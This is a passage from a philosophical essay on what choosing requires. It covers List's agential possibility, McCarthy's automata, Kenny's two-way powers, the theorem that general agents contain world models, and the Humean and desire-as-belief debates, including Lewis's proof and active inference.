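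Several of List's critics argue that he cannot set the physical facts aside. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the atomic slit case to argue that physical information bears on what an agent can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a probabilistic model, built on assumptions he thinks List must accept, in which physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List is still committed to the merely hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to avoid.

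List can answer that the coin is a bad comparison, because no science needs the state "coin under the cup", whereas the human sciences need beliefs and preferences. This is a good reason to think that agent-level states are real, but a weaker reason to think that the teacher, whose brain was in fact in state *b*, could have walked. The objection therefore has some force as a point about free will, but volition doesn't depend on whether the objection succeeds, since Jones chose without having an alternative.

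Even if List is right about agential possibility, it would not be enough for choice. He says that any system we can describe at two levels may be deterministic at one and not at the other. For example, a storm described by its average pressure and temperature may have several possible futures, but it doesn't choose among them.

McCarthy has a definition of "can" that doesn't rely on coarse description. To find out what one part of a machine can do, we disconnect its outputs and ask what would happen if we sent other signals down the same wires. In one of his examples, three automata start in state 0, and the second raises its state by an amount that depends on the signals from the other two. The first automaton's rule makes it send a 2, so the second skips state 1 and can never return to it. If the first had sent a 1, the second would have gone to state 1. McCarthy says the first automaton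 can put the second in state 1 but won't. The third can't, because the 2 takes the second past state 1 whatever the third sends.

This system is deterministic and fully described, yet the first automaton still has an alternative because of its position in the system, and it doesn't need to represent anything to have one. McCarthy therefore distinguishes having choices from knowing what they are. He also explains that a deterministic program that decides by reasoning should count many actions as things it can do, because until it has finished reasoning, it hasn't worked out which one it will perform. The teacher is in the same position at ten to eight. To decide between the two journeys, she has to treat both as open, whether or not physics already determines which one she will take.

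### How much must a chooser represent?

The least demanding proposal is that a single idea is enough. The psychologist William James, in *Psychology / Briefer Course* (1892), describes lying in bed on a cold morning, unable to make himself get up. Then he starts thinking about the day ahead, forgets the warmth and the cold, and thinks that he must lie there no longer. Nothing in his mind opposes the thought, and he finds that he is already up. James calls this ideo-motor action. He holds that every idea of a movement tends to produce the movement unless a rival idea blocks it, and he suggests a test. If you imagine crooking your finger while keeping it straight, the finger tingles but stays straight, because you are also thinking of keeping it still. If you then think only of the movement, the finger bends.

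James thinks that getting out of bed in this way is voluntary, and we can agree. It is less clear that he chose to get up, since he had been trying to decide for some time and got up only when he stopped trying. Aristotle's distinction between voluntary and chosen acts fits the case well, because one idea was enough to produce a voluntary act, but James had nothing to settle.

The smallest set of options a person could choose between is doing something and not doing it. James says that much of deliberation consists in finding ways to think about doing or not doing a single act. But the person must also represent not doing it as an option. Someone getting out of bed represents staying there as an option if her grasp of what staying would mean can affect what she does. If she never thinks of staying, the fact that she would stay if she failed to get up isn't enough. If she gets up because she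 would otherwise miss her train, and would stay if she heard that the train wasn't running, she has chosen to get up.

A chooser needn't have both options in mind when she decides. James distinguishes five types of decision, and in four of them the losing option has mostly left her mind by the time she decides. She may find that the reasons clearly favor one option, let some accident sway her, find herself acting as if by a discharge of her nerves, or have a sudden change of mood that alters what she cares about. She keeps the option she is giving up in mind only in the fifth type, which involves a feeling of effort. James thinks this type is rare. He guesses that men like Luther often decide by discharge, when a passion breaks through the scruples that held it back.

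Habits don't meet even the minimal requirement. Suppose the teacher sets off for the bus stop on a Saturday because she does so every weekday. She is able to think of staying at home, but the situation sets her walking however much or little she values catching the bus that day, so she hasn't chosen to go. Skilled acts are harder to classify. A pianist who improvises a fast run doesn't consider the notes she leaves out, and it would be odd to say that she chose each one she played. But she may choose to stop and let the bass player take over, and then she has some grasp of the alternative, which is to carry on. Philosophers who explain improvisation without representations could be right about the notes and wrong about the choice to stop. The absence of conscious thought doesn't settle whether someone represents alternatives. List allows that evaluating options can be fast and instinctive,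 and experimenters have looked for traces of unchosen routes in the brains of rats, which can't report their thoughts.

At the other extreme, a chooser might represent her options as a set. McCarthy notes that a typical chess program lists the legal moves, scores each one, and plays the highest-scoring move. A human player compares the consequences of different moves in detail, and can also think about the available moves as a whole. Players call a position cramped if it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they may try to cramp an opponent without having any other plan. McCarthy wants robots to do something similar, such as noticing that they have too few options and arranging to have more next time.

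Choosing doesn't require judging the range of options as a whole. A child who picks the bigger biscuit has no view about whether the plate offers a good range. Thinking about the range matters when people make choices about their own options, such as whether to save money or keep a job offer open.

Choosing doesn't require comparing one option with another either. McCarthy mentions that a program may play the first move that is good enough for its purpose, and people often buy houses this way. If someone views a house, finds that it has everything she needs and buys it, she has chosen it, even if she has seen no others. She compared the house with a standard and would not have bought it if it had fallen short. So she did represent two options, buying the house and not buying it. This takes less than the comparison Aquinas had in mind, but more than Hobbes's account requires of the hungry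 dog, whose last appetite determines what it does, whatever it thinks of the alternative.

McCarthy grants the chess program a little free will because it considers alternatives. List doesn't, because we can explain a simple chess computer just as well by treating it as a device that converts each position into the next. They disagree about what counts as considering alternatives, but neither thinks that storing the legal moves in memory would be enough.

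### Two-way powers

The best argument that a chooser must represent at least doing and not doing draws on an idea from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Kenny built on a contrast, which Scotus had taken from Aristotle, between rational powers and powers like heat. Dry paper must burn when a flame touches it. But a woman who speaks French can either answer a question she hears in French or keep silent, even when nothing prevents her from answering. Her ability is a two-way power because she can use it or not when all the conditions for using it are in place.

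If an agent has a two-way power, refraining can be something the agent does, just as acting can. A stone makes no noise, but its silence isn't something it does. The woman counts as keeping silent because she takes answering to be something she could do now and doesn't do it. If she hadn't heard the question, she would have been just as quiet, but she wouldn't have been keeping silent in answer to it. So an agent needs some grasp of both the act and leaving it undone to exercise a two-way power in either direction. If volition is a two-way power, then every chooser represents at least two options.

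The locked room doesn't refute this argument either. Kenny, as quoted by List, thinks that doing something freely requires "both the ability and the opportunity not to do" it. The man in the room can still walk, so he has the ability to leave and lacks only the opportunity. Black likewise leaves Jones's capacities as they were and takes away his opportunity to use them differently. List suggests treating Frankfurt's cases similarly, by asking whether the obstacle is in the agent or in the environment. The two-way power that volition needs could then be the ability alone, even if freedom also requires the opportunity.

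The argument's weak point is the step from holding back to representing alternatives. A cat that has crouched to pounce may wait until the bird comes closer. It may represent pouncing now and pouncing later, or, as James's account would allow, one tendency to move may be blocking another. Kenny can't deny that the cat is a chooser on the grounds that its wants determine what it does, since he allows a person's wants to determine what she does. He counts himself as having the opportunity to strangle a kitten so long as he could do it if he wanted to. The argument shows that choosing requires a grasp of two options, but we could learn whether cats have that grasp only from evidence about cats.

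### Does competence require a model?

Another approach is to ask whether anything could act well in a complicated world without representing the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could, because the world is its own best model and an intelligent system can react to it directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned to predict its environment, which seems to refute Brooks.

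In the model, the environment is a set of states with a set of actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state will be $s'$ with some probability $p$. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or an either-or combination of such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have.

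The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.8, and we don't know this but a robot acts as if it did. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most $r$ times in ten pulls, or press a red button and have it open more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is about 0.68, so the best first move is red. When $r$ is 8, the chance of more than eight is about 0.38, so the best first move is green. By raising $r$ from 0 and watching for the switch, we learn that the probability is close to 0.8, without opening up the robot. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment. The gap between each estimate $\hat p$ and the true probability $p$ has an upper limit:

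$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent competent to depth 101, and at most 0.0075 for one competent to depth 10,001.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops these last two assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The assumption of competence is harder to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that real agents do well on some tasks and fail on others, so their knowledge of the world is fragmentary. Richens and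 colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. To have the best chance of opening a door on the next step, an agent needs to know which lever is most reliable, but not how reliable each one is. The theorem therefore shows that wide competence requires a predictive model, in a particular sense of "model", but not that choosing does. A toddler who wants a biscuit now can pick one without being competent at long sequences of arbitrary goals.

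Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes researchers applying it to systems as different as video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities, and they count an agent as containing one if its choices are enough to determine that estimate.

### The lookup table

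Adlam and colleagues consider the objection to their account of agency that an agent could pass the test with nothing inside it except an enormous table listing an action for every goal and history. They answer that such a table would be infeasible in any complex setting, since it would need an entry for every combination of, say, weather, bus times and goals. By Cifuentes's formula for the number of goals, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has so many goals of depth 1 alone that writing down their number would take more than $10^{29}$ digits.

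But for a given lever, Richens and colleagues' proof uses only about $n$ of those goals. A table of eleven first moves, one for each value of $r$ from 0 to 10, with the instruction to keep pulling the lever afterwards, would produce exactly the same behaviour as the robot in the example. The entries switch from red to green at 8, so a reader could work out that the lever opens the door about 80 per cent of the time. By the theorem's standard, this table contains a model of the lever.

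So the theorem doesn't rule out lookup tables, because a table that acts competently also counts as containing a model. In their answer, Adlam and colleagues do show that no real system could cover a complex world with a lookup table. A real system would have to exploit regularities, such as that rain makes walking worse. But it could store that regularity as a fact about how good walking is, without predicting that books will get wet.

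An agent that represents the lever's reliability also differs from the table in how it can be updated. If the lever wears out and works only half the time, the agent can change one estimate and all its choices about the lever will change accordingly, whereas somebody would have to correct the table entry by entry. This difference lies in how the choices are produced, so two systems with the same policy can differ in this way.

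### From a model to options

An agent can have a predictive model, even in the stronger sense, without representing a set of options. A passenger may know exactly what would happen if the driver turned the wheel left, but turning the wheel isn't an option for her. A model predicts what would follow from each action without specifying which actions, if any, the agent is now considering. In the lever example, we supplied the two alternatives when we set the goal.

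Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings widens the gap between what the policy encodes and what the agent uses or knows. In his proof, the best policy makes one informed first move and then acts at random. Because the goals concern states the agent may be unable to observe, it can achieve a goal without realising it. We would hardly say that such an agent considered each later step as an option.

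To represent its options, an agent must apply its model to at least one action that it could either take or not take, and the result must help determine whether it acts. The teacher does this when she thinks of the wet walk and turns towards the bus stop. We could test this by changing only what she expects from walking and seeing whether her choice changes. With a machine, we can also change its internal states directly. Claims that a language model represents its options need evidence from such interventions as well as evidence of skill.

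## Must a chooser value, and is valuing more than believing?

Even if the teacher could forecast both journeys perfectly, she would have no reason to prefer either one unless she cared how they turned out. Learning that the bus burns diesel, for example, would count against the bus only if she cared about pollution. Philosophers call this the Humean argument, after David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is "the slave of the passions". David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, concludes that without desires, nothing would ever move us to do one thing more than another.

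Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example of a shopping list helps explain why a description can't replace a desire. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists may be identical. But if butter is on the shopper's list and he has picked up margarine, he puts the margarine back. If the detective has written "butter" by mistake, he corrects the word. Beliefs are like the detective's list because we should change them when they don't match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list because we try to change the world to match them.

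Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* divides the Humean position into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change what people desire only if it starts from something they already desire. The analysis of volition doesn't need the second claim, because someone who reasoned her way to a completely new desire would still have a desire when she chose.

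Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" gives the standard account of how the two states work together. For Davidson, a person's reason for an act consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The teacher is in favour of keeping her books dry and believes that taking the bus will do so. Davidson calls the attitude a "pro-attitude", a term that covers cravings, moral convictions, tastes and long-term goals. The attitude and belief must also cause the act. If the teacher knows that a friend takes the same bus and likes seeing him, but would have taken it anyway and gave him no thought, then seeing him was not her reason for taking it.

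Davidson's pair explains what appealed to her about taking the bus, but not why she preferred it to walking. She is also in favour of exercise and believes that walking would provide it, so she has a pair for walking too. To choose, she needs something that makes one reason prevail over the other.

### Can a judgement move someone by itself?

The Humean argument is convincing for beliefs like "the bus is dry", but less so for beliefs like "I ought to take the bus", which do seem to favour an option. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some judgements of this kind can motivate people without relying on a prior desire. Suppose the teacher buys an umbrella in July because she will need it in November, though she feels no desire for one yet. A Humean will say she must already want to be comfortable in November. Nagel accepts that she wants this, in a sense, but he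 thinks we attribute the desire to her only because the thought of November moved her. He distinguishes desires like hunger, which arise in us, from desires we have because of reasons we recognise.

Nagel also points out that a desire for an end doesn't simply cause action. We understand why thirst would lead someone to put a coin in a drinks machine, but if it led him to put one in a pencil sharpener, we would think he had a strange compulsion. Reasoning therefore plays some part in motivation, and Nagel sees no reason why it should only pass on motivation from existing desires. A Humean can reply that wanting a drink partly consists in being disposed to do whatever one thinks will get one a drink. On this view, the man needs no motivation beyond his desire for a drink to use the machine, but he does need that desire.

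John McDowell argued in 1978 that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does. For example, she sees that a shy guest is miserable and goes over to talk to him. McDowell thinks that someone who felt no inclination to help wouldn't be seeing the guest's misery in quite the same way. Depression makes this hard to accept. A depressed woman may notice everything about the guest that she would have noticed before she became depressed, describe it in the same words, and still be unable to care. McDowell could insist that her perception has changed too, but if the only evidence for this is that she doesn't act, no case could count against his view.

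The Humeans risk a similar mistake. Lewis describes a department that has to hire either Neiss, your affable old friend, or the disagreeable Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy. You grit your teeth and vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be best. An opponent of Hume says that this belief moved you against all your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate. *Desire as belief II* (2009), a reissue of his 1996 sequel, notes that Hume also described some passions as calm. Lewis's answer fairly describes many people on hiring committees. But if Humeans call whatever moves you a desire just because it moves you, their view becomes true by definition.

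Nagel and McDowell still give no example of someone who chooses without favouring anything. The voter favours hiring Meane, and this moves her hand. She values it in the thin sense of the word, whether the state that moves her is a desire or a judgement. Nagel and McDowell can therefore agree with Hume that choosing requires valuing, and their dispute with him is about whether valuing is distinct from believing.

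### Ranking, feeling and endorsing

People use "valuing" to mean at least three things. It can mean ranking options, as when a chess player thinks that losing a knight is worse than losing a pawn. It can mean feeling drawn to something, as a smoker with a craving does. It can also mean endorsing something, as when someone believes that honesty is part of a good life.

"Free Agency", Watson's essay in his edited collection *Free Will* (1982), separates endorsement from wanting. In one example, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. He sees no value in hurting his opponent, not even a value outweighed by the importance of staying out of trouble. Watson also contrasts a man who chooses celibacy while thinking that he is giving up something good with a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The second man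 might have a reason to satisfy his desire in order to be rid of it, but a cold shower would serve that purpose just as well.

Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would, when calm and honest with herself, describe as making up a good and defensible life. He uses "valuing" only in this sense, so for him a kleptomaniac doesn't value stealing, though she may well value it in the thin sense. Watson still sees some connection between endorsement and motivation. We would doubt someone's claim to value learning Greek if she never had the slightest inclination to open a grammar book. He also says that we endorse some activities partly because of our appetites. For example, most people would think it a loss if they never felt hungry again and got all their nourishment from tasteless capsules.

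Watson's distinction explains how an action can be intentional but unfree, because a person can do what she most strongly wants instead of what she most values. She may still have chosen to do it. J. David Velleman doubts that anyone who acts intentionally must see some good in what she does. A man who is sick of everything may pick out the ugliest plate in the cupboard and smash it, even though he thinks this is stupid. He has still considered the plates, preferred one and thrown it. If choice required endorsement, he wouldn't have chosen the plate.

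Frankfurt describes a different kind of endorsement in his 1971 essay on desires about one's own desires, also in Watson's collection. He uses "second-order volition" to mean a desire that a particular desire move one to act. A wanton is a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals with desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults. He compares two addicts who can't resist the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other is a wanton, who may feel both a craving and an aversion but doesn't care which one he acts on.

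The wanton addict can choose, though he lacks something else important. Frankfurt says that a wanton can reason very well about how to get what he wants. Suppose the addict knows two dealers, compares their prices and how far away they live, and goes to the cheaper one. He has represented two options, ranked them, and acted on the ranking. If he hasn't chosen, then neither has a three-year-old who takes the red cup instead of the blue one. It is less clear whether the wanton chooses when he is torn between craving and aversion. If the outcome depends on what he expects from taking the drug and from refusing it, he has a ranking, even if he has never thought about it. If it depends only on which urge happens to peak when the drug is in front of him, he hasn't settled anything, just as the teacher settles nothing if the bus arrives during one of her swings between walking and riding.

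Watson has a different objection to Frankfurt. He argues that a second-order desire is just another desire, and someone could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. Adding desires about desires only increases the number of competing desires. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises. Watson replies that the commitment then matters, not the higher level of the desire. He adds that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and rarely which of their desires they want to act on. This seems right, since the teacher thinks about the bus rather than her desire to take it.

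Choice doesn't require a felt pull either. The voter who chooses Meane may feel only reluctance, and people fill in tax returns without enthusiasm. (Whether something that never feels anything could value at all is a separate question.) A felt pull also isn't enough for choice, since the squash player feels one but doesn't act on it. Choice requires a ranking that can move the chooser to act. A food critic can rank restaurants in a city he never intends to visit again, but that ranking has no effect on where he eats.

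### Options that tie

If a ranking moves the chooser, what happens when two options rank equally? In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands between two identical piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. The donkey is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although the example doesn't appear in his surviving works. Aquinas's hungry man and the traveller with three good ships are in the same position.

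In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discuss cases like that of a shopper who wants a can of tomato soup and finds a row of identical cans. She doesn't prefer any can to another, but she prefers having one to having none, so she takes one. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call this picking. They reserve "choosing" for cases in which a person takes one option because she prefers it to the others, as the shopper does when she takes soup rather than nothing.

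If picking counts as volition, the shopper's choice still depends on what she values. She doesn't value the can she takes more than the others, but she wouldn't have taken any can if she hadn't wanted soup. Her values explain why she takes a can, though not why she takes that particular one. The donkey also has good reason to eat from either pile. If a meal is worth 10 to it and starvation −100, going to either pile is 110 better than staying where it is, so the tie between the piles gives it no reason to stay.

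So the valuing claim should be weaker than it first appears. A chooser must rank the option she takes above at least one thing she could do instead, such as taking nothing, but she needn't rank it above every other option. The claim also holds in some cases where people seem to choose for no reason. In Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, volunteers flexed their wrists whenever they felt like it. They had no reason to prefer one moment to the next, but they had agreed to take part and preferred flexing at some point to spoiling the experiment.

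Suppose someone sitting alone crooks a finger without caring whether she does. A defender of Scotus's self-determining will could say that she simply chose to. But it's at least as natural to say that her finger moved as fingers do when people fidget, and that she had no question to settle. So the example isn't good evidence against the claim that choosing requires valuing, though this won't persuade someone who already believes in choices without values.

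Picking matters more to the sufficiency claim because the shopper, like the traveller, also needs a way to break ties. She could use a random number, which would take no more understanding or valuing than she already has.

### Options that neither tie nor win

Some choices are hard because the person values both options a great deal and can't say that either is better. Suppose a graduate could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and after a lot of thought she doesn't think either career is better. That doesn't mean she thinks they are equally good. If she did, any small improvement to one would settle the question. But if the law firm offers her another £500 a year, she will think the new offer better than the old one and still not think it better than a career in music.

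In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz took this failure of a small improvement to make one option better than the other as the mark of incommensurability. If the options are incommensurable, no assignment of utilities can represent her values. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal. If law and music had the same number, the improved law career would need a higher number than music. The formula for expected utility therefore assumes that a chooser ranks every pair of options, which she may not do.

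One career may instead be better by her own standards, though she doesn't yet know which. Or "better" may be too vague for the question to have an answer. Ruth Chang proposed in 2002 that such options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equal either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't settle the question. But Mozart was clearly more creative than some dreadful painter. If we imagine a series of slightly better painters leading from this one up to Michelangelo, Chang argues, no small step could turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't. So we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. The argument is good if small steps never have that effect, but someone who thinks "comparable" is a vague word will doubt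 that premise, as they would doubt that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

Raz and Chang also disagree about what happens when the graduate decides. For Raz, her reasons make both careers eligible but require neither, and she can choose music for the reasons in its favour without thinking that they defeat the reasons for law. Chang thinks that she can commit herself to music and thereby give herself a new reason to pursue it. If Chang is right, people sometimes come to value an option more because they chose it, so their values can't all be fixed before they choose.

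Either way, the graduate isn't picking. The shopper wouldn't care if the cashier swapped her can for the one next to it, but the graduate would care very much if somebody swapped her career. She values both careers, in different ways, and values each more than having no career. So a chooser can choose with an incomplete ranking, but the hard choice doesn't support the idea that she could choose without any ranking.

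### Weakness of will

In a 1970 paper, Davidson describes lying comfortably in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that missing one night won't do much harm and that getting up may spoil his sleep, so it would be better to stay in bed. But he still feels that he ought to brush them, and he wearily gets up. He acts against his own judgement without giving in to pleasure.

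Such cases are puzzling because they seem to conflict with two plausible principles. The first is that people who act intentionally do what they most want among the things they believe they are free to do. The second is that people who judge one thing better than another want it more. Together these principles imply that nobody intentionally acts against her judgement when she thinks she could follow it. Davidson keeps both principles by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. He judges that staying in bed is better given everything he has considered, but he doesn't draw the further conclusion that it is simply better. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) objects that this only rephrases the problem, and rejects the principle that people always want more what they judge to be better. This solution is simpler, and it lets us say that Davidson judged one thing better and wanted another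 more.

In the thin sense, his valuing was the want that got him out of bed, while his judgement in favour of staying was closer to endorsement. But, as with revealed preference, a want that we posit only to fit the action doesn't explain it. Watson makes the same complaint about saying that someone acted on her strongest desire, if "strongest" just means the one she acted on. We need to know what else would change the behaviour. Suppose a smoker reaches for a cigarette at eleven o'clock and then learns that it's herbal. She was acting on a value if she puts it back because it won't give her what she wants, but out of habit if she lights it anyway just because she always smokes at eleven.

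Weakness of will is good evidence that people's evaluative beliefs can differ from the states that move them. It isn't decisive because, as Watson mentions, a strong desire can temporarily change what a person thinks. The smoker may judge that one more cigarette would be best while the craving lasts, and think otherwise before and after. If so, she has changed her mind twice and never acted against her judgement. Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs can also say that the smoker has two conflicting beliefs, that there is some reason to smoke and that there is more reason not to. But then the belief in the weaker reason has the stronger effect on her, and neither what she believes nor how confident she is of it explains why.

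### Can desire be a kind of belief?

Lewis tried to settle the matter with a proof. His target, in *Desire as belief*, is the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Write $V(A)$ for how much she desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write $C$ for her credences, meaning her degrees of belief, and $\mathring{A}$ for the proposition that $A$ would be good. The thesis is that

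$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A}).$$

Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's first proof was complicated and that he later gave a simpler one, which goes as follows.

The thesis has to hold whatever a rational person learns. If she learns that $A$ is true, her desire for it should therefore equal her new credence that it is good, which is $C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. But Lewis assumes that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how much she desires it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) calls this assumption Invariance. If the thesis and Invariance both hold, then

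$$C(\mathring{A} \mid A) = C(\mathring{A}).$$

In other words, $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ must be independent, but they can't stay independent. Suppose $A$ is the proposition that the university has cancelled Monday's classes. The teacher thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it has and, independently, a 0.5 chance that this would be good. She therefore has a credence of 0.25 in each of four possibilities: the classes are off and this is good, they are off and this isn't good, they are on and cancelling them would be good, or they are on and cancelling them wouldn't be good.

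Now a reliable colleague tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out only the last possibility, so she now gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. Cancelling is good in two of them, so her credence in $\mathring{A}$ is 2/3. But cancelling is good in only one of the two possibilities in which the classes are cancelled, so her credence that it is good, given that it has happened, is still 1/2. According to the thesis, she should now desire the cancellation to degree 2/3, and if she then learned that it had happened, her desire should fall to 1/2. This contradicts Invariance. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis, since the only alternative he saw was to give up the standard rule for revising beliefs. Hájek and Pettit add that it doesn't help to require only that desire and belief be nearly equal, because the gap between them can be large.

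*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that Invariance is mistaken. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis uses, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of it would be. A tautology is never news, so its value stays fixed, conventionally at 0. That value is also the average of the values of $A$ and not-$A$, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the teacher thinks the bus strike is equally likely to be off or on, and values these at +4 and −4. If she becomes 90 per cent sure that the strike is off, and the difference between the two values stays at 8, they must become +0.8 and −7.2 to keep the average at 0. Once she is certain that the strike is off, hearing so again is worth nothing to her. Socrates similarly claims in Plato's *Symposium* that nobody can desire what he already has.

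This shows that Invariance is false if desire means welcoming news. But the difference between the values stayed at 8 throughout, and the teacher's choice depends on that difference. She still cares whether the buses run, even though she is sure they will. So Lewis's assumption is more plausible for the kind of valuing that choice requires than for hoping.

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied to Lewis with a different thesis. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Price's version equates desire with a conditional belief:

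$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A).$$

On this version, the teacher desires the cancellation to the extent that she thinks it would be good if it happened. Her desire is 1/2 both before and after her colleague speaks, and it doesn't change if she learns that the classes are off, because the formula already supposes that they are. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't affect this version.

Lewis accepted this but thought it committed Price to a much stronger claim. As Campbell reconstructs his answer, the conditional version amounts to the claim that every rational person desires things in proportion to how likely they make one proposition, that something objectively good happens. Two rational people with the same evidence and the same starting beliefs would then have to want the same things. Campbell replies that the proposition could differ from person to person. He also objects that Lewis's proof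 treats $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ as logically separate propositions, when the thesis itself implies that the probability of $\mathring{A}$ is a conditional probability, given $A$. But he admits that earlier work by Lewis casts doubt on whether any proposition could have a probability that always behaves this way.

If yardsticks differ between people, we still need valuing as well as belief to explain their choices. Suppose the teacher and her neighbour have exactly the same credences, but her yardstick is whether her books stay dry and his is whether he gets some exercise. Since they share all their beliefs, a belief can't be what gives them different yardsticks. Some other fact about each of them must do that, and it explains why she takes the bus and he walks when both have seen the same forecast.

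Hájek and Pettit avoid the proof in another way, by questioning Lewis's assumption that $\mathring{A}$ is the same proposition for everyone and at all times. If the meaning of "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind, as the meaning of "here" depends on her location, then the proposition can change whenever her credences do, and the proof fails. For example, some philosophers think that when someone calls a thing good, she means that she approves of it. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since we can find propositions with matching probabilities for almost any pattern of desires. Hájek and Pettit think the reply can be easy and still succeed, provided that an independently plausible theory specifies which propositions to use.

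But if the teacher's belief that the bus is good is a belief that she approves of it, then it is true only if she already approves of the bus, so the belief doesn't replace her approval. Hájek and Pettit's other suggestion avoids this problem. They consider theories on which goodness is the same for everyone, and the right option is the one that produces the most goodness on average, according to the agent's own probabilities. A rational agent's desire for an option could then match her belief that it is right, without that belief being about any of her attitudes.

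Economists and philosophers have also looked for a thesis that allows for degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, and that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept this. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that even this thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a consistent version, but it assumes that propositions about value can change their content.

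This debate has less bearing on the distinctness claim than Lewis's title suggests. These theses are all about how a rational person's desires should match her beliefs, and two things can match without being the same thing, as a shop's stock can match its records. Valuing could therefore be distinct from believing even if Price or Hájek and Pettit are right, and if Lewis is right, he has refuted only one precise way of equating them. Weakness of will and depression are better evidence of distinctness, because in these cases motivation changes while beliefs, as far as anyone can tell, stay the same.

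### Preferences as predictions

A theory from neuroscience appears to do without desires in another way. According to active inference, which Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, an agent has a model of how its actions lead to observations, and it also has a probability distribution over the observations that it expects to make if all goes well. It predicts what it would observe under each plan and favours the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For a plan $\pi$, this is

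$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big].$$

Here $Q(o \mid \pi)$ is the agent's forecast of its observations $o$ if it follows the plan, and $P(o)$ is the distribution that encodes its preferences. The first term measures how much the forecast differs from the preferences. The second measures ambiguity, which is how uncertain the agent would be about what it would observe even if it knew the state $s$ of the world.

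Suppose the teacher will observe only whether her books are wet or dry on arrival, and that there is nothing ambiguous about this, so that the second term is 0. Her preferences give dry books a probability of 0.9. If she walks, she forecasts a 0.8 chance of wet books, and her score is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.36.$$

If the bus gives her only a 0.1 chance of wet books, her forecast matches her preferences exactly and the score is 0, so she takes the bus. Now suppose her forecasts stay the same but her preferences give *wet* books a probability of 0.9. Walking then scores about 0.04 and the bus about 1.76, so she walks. Her choice depends on both her forecasts and her preferences, and changing either can reverse it, just as changing either the probabilities or the utilities could in the earlier formula. Here the logarithm of $P(o)$ serves as the utility.

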